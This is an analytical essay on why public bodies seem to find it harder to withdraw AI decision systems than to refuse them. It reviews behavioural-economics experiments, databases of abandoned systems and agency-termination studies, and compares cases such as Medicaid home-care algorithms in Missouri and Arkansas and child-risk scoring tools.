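Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied Harvard employees' real choices of health insurance. Among staff aged 52 to 61, half of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan in 1986, compared with a quarter of recent enrollees. Only about 3 per cent of employees changed plan in a typical year. Some had a good reason to stay, since leaving Blue Cross could mean changing doctors. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 people moved to it in one year, about 5 per cent of everyone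 enrolled. Employees accepted a modified version of their existing plan more readily than a different kind of plan. If officials feel the same way, they will prefer repairing an AI system to withdrawing it.

### Doing nothing or keeping things as they are

Keeping a running system usually requires no action and also preserves the status quo, so omission bias (a preference for inaction) and status quo bias (a preference for the present arrangement) cannot be distinguished in most real cases. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two by describing situations in which the present arrangement would change unless somebody acted to keep it. Participants favoured letting it change. They showed no preference for the present arrangement when both options required action, but they still preferred inaction when both options led to something new. Ritov and Baron concluded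 that status quo bias was largely a result of omission bias.

Schweitzer's 1994 experiments supported only part of that conclusion. He too found that people preferred inaction when neither option preserved the status quo, but he found that they also preferred the status quo when inaction was not an option. In their own 1994 experiments, Baron and Ritov then found an attachment to the status quo that was independent of omission bias.

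This distinction affects how well an expiry date would work. If officials mainly dislike acting, an expiry date makes withdrawal more likely, because they would have to act to renew the system. If they are attached to the present arrangement, they may renew the system every time without much thought. Together, the experiments suggest that an expiry date would help, but less than the 1992 results alone would imply.

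### Owning something and acquiring it

People also tend to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave $6 coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 students and let the students trade them. The mugs went to alternate seats regardless of taste, so about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but no more than four did in any of the four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. The students had already traded tokens with a fixed cash value almost exactly as economic theory predicts, so they understood the procedure.

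In another of these experiments, with 77 students, owners were more reluctant to sell than buyers were to spend. The median owner asked for $7.12 for a mug, and the median buyer offered $2.87. Other students owned nothing and chose between a mug and a sum of cash, and their median value for the mug was $3.12. Owners and choosers could both go home with either a mug or money, yet the owners valued the mug at more than twice as much. Franciosi, Kujal and colleagues (1994) re-examined the procedure in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* and found no evidence that the sellers' extra wealth or the roles of buyer and seller explained such gaps.

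Users of an AI system may come to value a quicker decision or a lighter caseload in the same way. In the earlier arithmetic, a body with a benefit of 10, a launch cost of 2 and a removal cost of 3 refused a system at a harm above 8 and withdrew it at a harm above 13. If the benefit felt twice as large once the body had it, the body would withdraw the system only at a harm above 23. The doubling comes from experiments with mugs, however, and the figure may be quite different for office software. Kahneman and colleagues would not expect the effect where the owner can easily get a perfect substitute at a lower price, so losing a tool should bother staff less if an equally good one is available.

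The endowment effect can also count against an AI system. The algorithm in Arkansas cut care hours that patients already had. Anyone who later proposed restoring the hours could appeal to that loss, at least until people came to see the lower number as normal.

### People who chose the system themselves

These effects can all affect decision-makers who did not choose the present arrangement. In the investment question, for example, a great-uncle had chosen it. Escalation of commitment, by contrast, is the tendency to put more into a failing project that one chose oneself.

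In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive who gives research money to one of a company's two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others were told that someone else had chosen it. They then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million of the new money, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division about $9 million. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports only partial support for Staw's findings, so a theory of AI withdrawal should not rely heavily on them.

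If escalation makes withdrawal harder, a new head of department should find it easier to withdraw a failing tool than the person who launched it, whereas omission bias and status quo bias should affect them both. In a 1997 field study that covered 132 California banks over nine years, Staw, Barsade and Koput found a similar pattern. Banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers also have a tactical reason to write off bad loans, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors.

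Escalation of commitment to an AI system may look like conscientious repair. An official who keeps paying for new versions and retraining could be fixing the tool or defending her original choice, and observers can't tell which from the spending alone.

### When a bad result makes people act

Most of these experiments leave out the system's earlier poor performance, which features in nearly every argument over withdrawal. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) asked 165 students at Leiden University which of two football coaches would feel more regret. One changed three players before a match and the other kept the same team, and both lost 3–0.

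| What students heard about the previous match | More regret for the coach who made changes | More regret for the coach who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 14 |
| Both teams won 4–0 | 50 | 5 |
| Both teams lost 4–0 | 18 | 37 |

Most students thought that, once a team had lost, a coach who did nothing would feel worse than one who changed three players. Zeelenberg and colleagues explain this by saying that a bad result gives people a reason to act, which makes inaction the unusual choice. An official who has seen proof of harm may likewise worry more about regretting inaction than about regretting a withdrawal. However, changing three players is more like repairing a system than withdrawing it. The students were also predicting other people's feelings rather than making a decision themselves.

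Regret can also change with time. Gilovich and Medvec found in 1994 that when people look back over their lives, they mostly regret things they did not do. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a register of replications, records a mixed result for a 2022 attempt to repeat this work, with weaker effects in three studies and no support in another. Even if the pattern is real, regret over not acting may come too late to influence an official who expects to change jobs within two years.

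People may give up on algorithms more quickly than on other things. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid participants for accurate forecasts, such as how well MBA applicants would do on their course. Participants had to choose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, which were sometimes their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

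This would reverse the asymmetry, since people would accept a proposed algorithm and then reject it after seeing a few errors, even if it was better than the alternative. But neither forecaster was the default in this experiment, so it shows how people respond to seeing errors, not to a system already in place. Participants also saw the mistakes directly, whereas the head of a benefits office mostly hears about them from claimants, many of whom never learn that an algorithm was involved.

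Later experiments narrowed the finding. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting caseworkers override a tool's scores might therefore protect the tool from withdrawal, even if the overrides do not improve its decisions. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People therefore do not distrust algorithms in general, and their trust seems to depend heavily on what they have seen an algorithm do.

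### The experiment that is missing

Opinion polls cannot supply the missing evidence. A poll that asks whether a government should stop using AI to assess benefit claims measures what people think of the system, but not whether they would have rejected it when it was only a proposal.

A direct test could use Ritov and Baron's method of separating inaction from the status quo. Respondents would play a councillor deciding about a tool that assesses benefit claims. They would all read the same results from another city, so that there would be no better evidence for a system already running than for one not yet started. They would also learn that starting and stopping cost nothing. Each respondent would then see one of four versions of the scenario.

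| | No system if the council does nothing | System in use if the council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed system | It starts only if the council approves it | It starts unless the council blocks it |
| Running system | It stops unless the council renews it | It continues until the council stops it |

Comparing the rows would show whether people favour a system because it is already running, and comparing the columns would show whether they favour whatever happens without a vote. The usual comparison mixes the two effects because it sets a proposal that needs approval against a running system that continues until someone stops it.

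The researchers would also vary the tool's error rate, telling some respondents that it wrongly rejects 2 in 100 valid claims and others that it rejects 5, 10 or 20. For each version, they could find the error rate at which half the respondents want no system. This would give a threshold for refusing the tool and a threshold for stopping it, in the same units. If the effect were as large as in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires, about 120 people in each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at an error rate that splits opinion evenly. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, between 50 and 60 per cent, would take nearly 400 people in each version. Telling some respondents that they had approved the launch themselves would test for escalation, and adding a removal cost would show how much of the gap between the two thresholds a real cost can explain.

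An agency that cannot run an experiment on itself can use Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. If the agency resists both cutting and raising the share of claims it scores by algorithm, it should be able to explain why the current share is about right. A good reason would be that the remaining claims are too complicated to score. If its only reason is that this is the current share, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

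Whether to run a system at all is a yes-or-no question, so it needs a slightly different version of the test. The office could imagine that a fault switched the tool off last month, that staff have since gone back to assessing claims by hand, and that restarting the tool would take no money or effort. If the office would restart it, it thinks the tool is worth having. If it would leave the tool off, the only good reason to keep it running today is to avoid the expense and disruption of returning to manual assessment. The office can estimate these and check whether they are large enough to justify keeping the tool.

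### From individuals to agencies and councils

Experiments on individuals can show that people can treat the same option differently once it is in place, and under what conditions. Because an agency decides through votes, advice and rules that can strengthen or weaken this bias, the experiments cannot show how often the bias determines what an agency does.

A majority vote can make a small bias larger. Suppose nine councillors vote independently, and each behaves like the average student in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's study on a question that would otherwise split them evenly. Each has a 59 per cent chance of voting to keep a system that is already running, but a 41 per cent chance of voting to launch one that is only proposed. A majority would then keep the running system about 71 per cent of the time and launch the proposed one about 29 per cent of the time. The 18-point gap in each councillor's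 votes becomes a 42-point gap in the council's decisions. Real councillors often vote with their party, which makes the result depend on a few leaders. Requiring written reasons or an outside evaluation might reduce the bias, though none of these experiments tested that.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real life than in their questionnaires. Real decision-makers have often lived with a choice for a long time and defended it to others, and their organisations may press them to keep it. Officials also face real consequences, which could make them more careful or more afraid of blame.

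The questionnaires also made clear that students had a choice and listed the alternatives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that in everyday life people may not notice they have a decision to make. An agency has to consider a system before launching it, but can then run it for years without anyone considering whether to withdraw it.

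## What collections of abandoned systems show, and what they cannot

Experiments cannot show how often real organisations give up an AI system, or at what stage, so researchers have tried to find out by collecting cases of systems that governments and companies dropped. In the largest collection, 85 per cent of the systems had already been launched when their owners dropped them. This does not show that withdrawal is easy, because the way the researchers found their cases would produce a high figure even if withdrawal were very hard.

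### How the researchers found their cases

Between February and September 2020, Redden and colleagues looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked researchers and campaign groups for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They found 61 systems, 33 of them in North America, and warned that the list might be incomplete.

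Johnson and colleagues studied campaigns against algorithms, including unsuccessful ones. In 24 of their 40 cases an organisation gave up the system, and in the other 16 it was still in use when they wrote. They chose the cases from a longer list, aiming for variety and enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer brought new themes. This is a sensible way to learn how campaigns unfold, but cases chosen this way can't show how often campaigns succeed in general.

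Chappidi and Singh started from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field describing the owner's response for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and read the 143 entries that matched. They discarded 52, mostly because no AI system was involved, or the owner had only updated the system or had brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems.

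The collections overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Johnson and colleagues also searched the AIAAIC Repository, and their collection and that of Redden and colleagues both include PredPol and the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI.

### When the systems stopped

Of the 61 cases Redden and colleagues collected, public bodies stopped 3 systems during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after implementation. The other 18 are bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. Redden and colleagues are unsure whether some of these really came before any use, because police forces may already have tried the technology through outside products such as Clearview AI. A general ban also differs from refusing a particular system, because it can be imposed when nobody has proposed one. Excluding the bans and moratoriums, public bodies stopped 31 of 43 systems, or 72 per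 cent, after implementation.

Even these categories depend on judgement. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried a predictive policing system called PRECOBS and asked outside experts to review it. Redden and colleagues write in one place that the state used PRECOBS from 2015 to 2019 and then stopped, and in another that the review informed a decision not to implement it.

In Chappidi and Singh's collection, 77 of the 91 systems stopped after deployment. About 5 per cent stopped as proposals and another 5 per cent during a pilot. Because the collection mostly covers systems already in use, Chappidi and Singh also asked the 28 practitioners in their survey about projects their organisations had dropped. The practitioners described 12, only one of which had reached deployment. Nine had ended between defining the problem and evaluating the model, and two while the team was retraining the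 model. The survey is too small, and its volunteers too unusual, to show what share of projects end early, but it does show that researchers can easily find early endings by asking insiders instead of searching public records.

### The systems missing from the count

A council that drops a proposal after a disappointing demonstration has no reason to announce the decision. If it switches off a tool that has made decisions about thousands of people, the news is much more likely to get out. Most recorded cases of abandonment will therefore come after launch, even if organisations reject far more systems than they withdraw.

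The collections also don't record how many systems owners could have stopped. To compare rates of withdrawal and refusal, a researcher would need to count all the running systems with serious evidence of harm, including those their owners kept, and all the proposals with equally serious evidence against them, including those that went ahead.

The invented figures below show how much the denominator matters. Two countries have the same record on proposals, and officials in each withdraw 60 running systems. In each country, 5 per cent of refusals and 70 per cent of withdrawals become public.

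| | Proposals, both countries | Running systems, country A | Running systems, country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems facing equally bad evidence | 200 | 200 | 75 |
| Systems stopped | 160 | 60 | 60 |
| Share stopped | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Stops that become public | 8 | 42 | 42 |

A researcher would find 50 stopped systems in each country, 42 of them (84 per cent) stopped after launch. Yet officials in country A are far more willing to refuse a bad system than to withdraw one, while officials in country B are equally willing to do either. If country B had only 60 bad systems running, its officials would have withdrawn all of them, and withdrawal would be easier than refusal, but the public record would be the same.

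Nobody has the real figures for the top row. Most of the governments that Redden and colleagues studied did not publish a register of their automated systems, although Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York did and France was preparing one. A register would give the number of running systems. To test the claim, it would also need to keep entries for withdrawn systems, list rejected proposals, and record the evidence against each.

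The 91 abandoned systems make up about 4 per cent of the incident database's 2,109 entries, but that share is not a useful measure of how often owners withdraw systems. Each entry is an incident, so one product can account for several. Some of the incidents may also have been too minor to stop a launch.

### The reasons on record

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to a decision, so one system can be counted under several factors. The most common factor, in 31 of the 61 cases, was the public body's own doubt about whether the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed in 26 cases, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. The legal action count includes nine cases in which city councils passed bans, so fewer than 19 involved lawsuits. Officials' concerns about privacy or fairness contributed in 13 cases, critical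 reviews by government bodies in 12 and political intervention in 8.

Of the 31 systems stopped after implementation, 17 had received critical media coverage and 18 had faced a government review or legal challenge. These figures probably overstate how much outside pressure is needed for a withdrawal, because Redden and colleagues found cases partly by searching the news and so were less likely to find systems that agencies had quietly switched off. Even so, 14 of the 31 had no critical coverage on record, which suggests that such coverage is not always necessary.

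Chappidi and Singh's two sources differ greatly on why organisations abandon AI systems. For most factors, the number of database cases differs slightly between the paper's text and its table, and the figures below follow the table. The survey column covers only the 12 projects that organisations dropped.

| Factor | Incident database (91 systems) | Survey (12 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
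| Feedback or resistance from users, staff, the public or others | 45 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems with data, the model or its testing | 23 | 11 |
| Organisational priorities and support | 10 | 8 |
| Money, expertise or computing power | 4 | 6 |

The way these cases were collected may explain why ethical concerns appear to stop running systems, while problems with data and budgets appear to stop proposed ones. The database exists to record controversies, so most of its cases involve ethical concerns. Its contributors also see a system from outside, whereas the practitioners know about the budget and the quality of the data, so an insider describing a withdrawn system might have mentioned money too.

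Owners' explanations do not settle why systems were abandoned. Johnson and colleagues found that few owners gave any public reason. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it, which may have been the real reason or just the least embarrassing one to give.

The survey also shows that a full count of projects stopped early would not be enough to test the claim. One team that wanted to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuse had trouble establishing which vessels were really offenders, and gave up before building anything. Its decision does not show how much evidence of harm the organisation would have needed to refuse the system. Counting every such project as a refusal would make organisations look much more cautious before launch than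 they are.

### What separated fast withdrawals from slow ones

Johnson and colleagues built timelines and included systems still in use, so their collection can show more about delay than the other two. They divide a typical campaign into six phases, which can repeat or overlap. Critics discover the system or its harm, diagnose what is wrong, spread the news and enter a dialogue with the owner. The owner or an authority then makes a decision. If the decision goes against the system, the owner moves away from it in the last phase, the system's "death".

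Much of the delay came before anyone talked to the system's owner. The New York police used Clearview AI's facial recognition for months before the public learned of the contract. People who talk to a chatbot know it exists and can post its bad advice online the same day, which helps explain why consumer products were withdrawn faster.

Public notice also affects whether opponents can stop a system before launch. Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn, could fight their landlord's plan for facial recognition because they knew about it before it was installed. If an owner keeps a system secret until it is running, outside critics can only ask for its withdrawal. Secrecy therefore increases the number of systems stopped after launch, even if it doesn't make them easier to stop.

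Critics who knew about a system still had to show what was wrong with it. Independent audits were among the most effective triggers of abandonment. One audit, Gender Shades, measured how the accuracy of commercial facial recognition varied with race and gender, and many organisations cited it when they suspended sales or use. Outsiders could not test a system this way if only officials could run it. In Spain, a non-profit group instead had to telephone women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, an algorithm that estimates the risk of further domestic violence. Jordan's government would not reveal which poverty indicators its cash-aid algorithm used, and it was still running the algorithm in 2024.

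Systems that other work depended on were also harder to drop, because of the "domino effect" on everything around them.

Owners chose to withdraw most of the abandoned systems, which counts against the view that they give up a system only when forced to. But "chose" here includes decisions made during a public outcry. Ending a system through a court or regulator, as happened with SyRI, often took several years. New laws banning a particular kind of algorithm were quicker than asking courts to apply existing laws.

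Courts may not cause all of that delay. Critics usually sue after the owner has refused to stop, so the cases that reach court tend to involve the most resistant owners and would probably have been slow anyway. The other factors are also hard to separate because they often occur together. A typical chatbot's users know about it, anyone can test it, and few other processes depend on it. With 40 hand-picked cases, Johnson and colleagues could identify these patterns but not measure how much each factor contributed.

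### How often public bodies end

Political scientists who study government agencies have a list that includes terminated ones, but AI researchers have no comparable list of AI systems. The United States Government Manual, an official directory, has an appendix of agencies terminated since 1933. Even with such a list, researchers have reached very different conclusions about how often public bodies end.

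Kaufman's 1976 study tested the long-held belief that agencies never die and found that only 27 had ended. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put this at 15 per cent of the federal agencies that existed in 1923. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, gave the figure as 27 of 421, or 6 per cent, because he included agencies that Kaufman found in 1973 but not in 1923. Those newer agencies had been at risk of closure for less time.

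Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Boin and colleagues traced 63 New Deal organisations created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that 16 still existed in 2007.

Government programmes end too. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that people believe programmes last forever because they look at survivors such as Social Security and never see the dull ones that failed. He cited a 2010 study by Berry, Burden and Howell, in which a federal programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 34 to 40 per cent would change or end within a decade.

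The studies cover different lengths of time, so yearly rates compare them more fairly than total shares do. For Lewis and for Boin and colleagues, the rate below is the number of endings divided by the combined years that the agencies existed.

| Study | What it followed | Share ended | Endings a year per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Federal agencies existing in 1923, checked in 1973 | 15% | About 0.3 |
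| Lewis | Federal agencies created 1946–1997 | 59% | 3.8 |
| Boin and colleagues | New Deal organisations, followed to 2007 | 75% | 2.5 |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Federal programmes in their first ten years | Not comparable | 4 to 5, including programmes that changed |

Much of the difference comes from the agencies' ages. Kaufman studied agencies that had survived until 1923, and he admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". *Political learning from rare events* finds that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency starts, and 54 per cent of the New Deal organisations lasted no more than 12 years. A study of old agencies therefore misses the period when closure is most likely. Most AI systems in government are young, so the higher termination rates are probably the better guide to them, if agencies and AI systems are comparable at all.

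The studies also define endings differently. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions have all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carry on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it set up a Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviews this research and compares two studies that each covered 23 years. One counted reorganisations and name changes as endings and reported that 58 per cent of its organisations had ended. The other did not count name changes but did count the end of an organisation's governance structure, and reported 71 per cent. Kuipers and colleagues found that researchers interested in politicians' control of government tend to count more changes as endings than those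 interested in how organisations adapt and survive.

High death rates among agencies do not disprove the claim that stopping is harder than refusing. Nobody has a list of the agencies that Congress considered and declined to create, so these studies, like the AI collections, cannot compare how often governments stop with how often they refuse. Lewis also found that political turnover was a main cause of closures, with new majorities closing agencies that their opponents had set up. A government could therefore be very reluctant to close its own agencies even if the overall death rate were high. The New Deal organisations count against this reading, since 83 per cent of those that ended did so while the Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress.

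### Systems that come back

It is as hard to tell whether an AI system has ended as whether an agency has. After losing the Los Angeles police as a customer, PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". Palo Alto also dropped its contract, but public records showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of other US cities, many of them undisclosed until then. In 2023 SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, acquired intellectual property from Geolitica, and a year later SoundThinking still maintained versions of the predictive software.

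Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one user has dropped it, which is why they include PredPol. This rule suits a study of campaigns, but a product that meets it may still be on sale.

Malta appointed a new board for its halted video surveillance programme, which is closer to a reversal. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but then continued operating in Pittsburgh, so it paused in one place rather than withdrawing the technology. HireVue repaired its algorithm for screening job applicants by removing facial analysis and keeping the rest.

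Chappidi and Singh conclude that abandoned systems are likely to return, but their collection cannot show how likely this is. They excluded systems that had already returned from their set of 91, and they do not say how many of the 52 entries they discarded were such systems. Owners who withdrew a system in 2025 had also had only a few months to bring it back when Chappidi and Singh searched the database.

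Projects dropped before launch also return. Many of the surveyed practitioners said their organisation would probably revisit a dropped project, for example if it had more time or staff were less busy. In three cases, the organisation had found it cheaper or easier to have an outside developer build the system. A council that drops its own chatbot for lack of programmers may buy one the following year, so a study of returning systems would have to follow projects dropped before launch as closely as withdrawn ones.

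## Similar systems stopped before launch and after it

Collections of abandoned systems mix chatbots with police software, so they cannot show whether the launch itself made a system harder to stop. A fairer comparison is between two systems that did similar work, one stopped before launch and the other after. There are such pairs in home care, child protection and welfare fraud. Officials often stopped the unlaunched system on less evidence of harm, but the slow withdrawals also had causes besides the launch.

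### Home care in Missouri and Arkansas

Missouri and Arkansas both used tools from interRAI, a supplier of care assessments, to automate decisions about Medicaid home care. Arkansas used an interRAI algorithm to set each person's weekly hours, while Missouri combined an interRAI questionnaire with its own scoring rule to decide who qualified for care.

In 2017, Missouri's legislature raised the score a person needed to qualify from 21 points to 24 to reduce spending. The state health department feared that this shut out the wrong people, so it hired consultants to write a new rule and published the first draft in December 2018. Upturn, a research and advocacy group, then worked with Legal Services of Eastern Missouri to test the draft on a sample of assessments. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) reports that the draft would have disqualified as many as 66 per cent of the people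 then eligible. The department had not intended cuts on that scale and changed the rule. Mercer, a consultancy, found that version 2.2 would still disqualify 19 per cent. The department revised the rule again and launched version 2.3 without another audit, relying on its own estimate that 8 to 9 per cent would lose eligibility.

Missouri therefore repaired its rule before launch instead of abandoning the project. From November 2021 the department ran the old and new rules together to meet the conditions attached to federal pandemic money, and anyone who qualified under either rule was accepted. Highland (2024) told care providers in *Level of Care Transformation Update* that the old rule would lapse after the state had spent the money and federal officials had closed the account. The new rule became the only one on 1 October 2024.

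By then 7,708 people had gained eligibility through the new rule, and 7,818 of about 68,000 participants risked losing care at their next annual review, according to KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024). Anyone who now proposes going back to the old rule must explain what will happen to the people who qualify only under the new one. In 2018 these people had little reason to defend the new rule because they could not know they would benefit. The department could protect both groups by running the two rules together again, but it would have to pay for more people. The department was still assessing people's level of care in April 2026, when Jameson (2026), in *Communicating Reassessment Results and LOC Determination to Participants*, told assessors not to present a result as final before a review team had confirmed it.

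In January 2016, Arkansas began using its algorithm instead of nurses' discretion to set care hours. Younger disabled people could previously receive up to 56 hours a week and elderly people up to 48, but the algorithm limited most recipients to fewer than 40, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Seven recipients sued a year later, alleging that their hours had fallen by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The lawsuit also exposed a mistake that recipients could hardly have found themselves. The vendor implementing the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, The Markup (2020) reported.

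A judge protected the seven plaintiffs within two weeks of the filing. Everyone else waited another 15 months, until 14 May 2018, when the court barred the algorithm across the state. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' timeline shows that the ruling concerned public notice, not whether the algorithm was accurate or fair. The department could have used the algorithm again after adopting the rule properly. It tried to bring the algorithm back that same week through an emergency rule, but the judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

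The department also had trouble finding another way to set the hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the plaintiffs, wanted nurses to set them again. The federal government normally paid about 70 per cent of the programme's cost and could withhold that money. A federal Medicaid official said the government would not approve nurses' discretion and had approved no alternative to the algorithm. Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid answered that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that the state had given the official a slanted account. By mid-June 2018, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 of the programme's 8,800 participants were due for an annual assessment.

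Arkansas had created much of this difficulty at launch. In 2016 it merged two older programmes into one, and federal officials approved the merger on the understanding that an objective tool would set the hours. The older programmes then expired. A state that had only considered the algorithm would still have had its nurses and federal approval to use them.

In 2019 the department switched to another computerised tool. De Liban said in a news report republished by KHOZ, a local radio station, that more than 2,000 of the programme's 8,000 to 9,000 participants lost their place within a few months, although the criteria had not changed. Three people sued because the department had cut their care while their appeals were pending. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) records that each received $120,000 and that the department agreed to change its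 appeals process. The lawsuit concerned the 2019 tool, which stayed in use, although Johnson and colleagues connect this payment with its predecessor, the 2016 algorithm.

The contrast between Missouri and Arkansas seems to support the claim, but it may only reflect how large a cut each state's officials would tolerate. Missouri would not launch a rule expected to remove 19 per cent of participants, while Arkansas fought to keep an algorithm that, by De Liban's account, cut care for about half of its own. Arkansas also launched a replacement that, if De Liban's figures are right, removed more than a fifth. Its officials may not have expected that result. If they did, they tolerated larger cuts than Missouri's officials both before and after launch, and comparing the states is weak evidence about the effect of launching.

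In a third case, Washington, DC, began using a new eligibility algorithm in July 2018. By the following April, 14 per cent of the 1,591 people it had reassessed had lost access to home care. Legal advocates then objected that assessors looked back over only three days instead of the previous seven, and that the score ignored a diagnosis of dementia. Osman and colleagues describe how the agency defended both choices. Criticism after launch changed little in Washington, although criticism before launch had changed Missouri's rule a great deal. But Missouri's critics had a test showing that two-thirds of participants might lose care, and a figure of 14 per cent might not have persuaded Missouri to change its rule either.

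The best comparison in this field comes from within Arkansas, because it involves the same agency and the same tool. In November 2025, *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (Hill, 2025) proposed removing the replacement tool from a neighbouring programme, which provides personal care under the state's ordinary Medicaid plan. Nurses would do the assessments instead, which was projected to save $6.2 million a year. A revised proposal, the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Notice of Rule Making* (June 2026), kept the nurses but had the tool's operator, Optum, check medical claims first. It projected savings of $2.2 million in the first financial year and $2.7 million in the second, though the two proposals may not have counted savings in the same way.

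The department planned to make this change in September 2026 while keeping the tool for the programme at the centre of the lawsuits. It said that federal rules do not require a standardised tool for ordinary personal care. No court had ordered the change, and the tool had been running for years. An agency can evidently choose to withdraw an established system when that saves money and the law allows an alternative, as the cost explanation predicts. The vendor's interests may matter too, since Optum would lose one task and gain another.

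### Scoring the risk to children

According to Redden and colleagues, New Zealand's government considered predictive risk modelling from 2012 to 2015. Researchers at the University of Auckland had built a model that used benefit and child-protection records to estimate which young children would suffer abuse or neglect. If the model worked, social workers could help families earlier. But only about half of the children in the highest-scoring tenth had a confirmed case of maltreatment by age five, so acting on the scores could have brought unfounded suspicion on many families. Officials planned to test the model by scoring newborns and waiting to see what happened to them. In 2015 the minister for social development, Anne Tolley, wrote on the proposal that these were children, "not lab rats", and stopped the study.

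The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe wanted to find vulnerable children by scoring their families. A parent's mental illness counted for 3,000 points, unemployment for 500 and a missed dental appointment for 300. The municipality needed an exemption from national rules to combine the records, and in 2018 the government proposed allowing such systems across the country. Critics objected to the surveillance of ordinary families, and the plan went no further. As in New Zealand, they objected on principle and didn't need to show that the system had harmed a child.

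Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the research on the model that New Zealand refused, later helped build a screening tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. That tool inspired Oregon's. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety Along the Life of a Case* describes a cautious start in December 2018, when only 11 trained screeners in two districts had access. They used the scores to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate. Although this was called a pilot, the tool influenced decisions about real families for more than three years, so it was effectively a deployed system.

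In spring 2022 the Associated Press reported on research into the Allegheny tool, which had flagged a disproportionate share of Black children for investigation. Two weeks later Oregon decided to drop its own tool. Senator Ron Wyden, who had questioned the department about racial bias, welcomed the decision. It looked like fear of blame, but a department spokesman told Willamette Week (2022) that the press coverage had played no part. He said the department had chosen in 2021 to replace its whole screening process with one called Structured Decision Making, which the tool did not fit.

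This explanation lets the department avoid admitting fault, which is a reason for caution, but it is plausible because a state would struggle to choose a new screening process in two weeks. The news story may have led the department to announce sooner a decision it was already likely to make. If so, Oregon is weaker evidence for the power of publicity than its timeline suggests, and stronger evidence that a system is easy to drop when its replacement is ready. The department said in a statement carried by PBS that the new process would completely replace the algorithm. That process, Structured Decision Making, is also a standardised way of assessing families, so Oregon did not return to unaided judgement.

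Illinois had less to replace when it dropped Rapid Safety Feedback, which its child-welfare department had used since 2015 to estimate the chance that a child would die or suffer serious injury within two years. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in December 2017 that the system had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 per cent or higher, but had failed to flag some children who later died. Caseworkers could not act on so many urgent alerts, and they may be falsely reassured when a child in serious danger is not flagged. The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme and told the newspaper that it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

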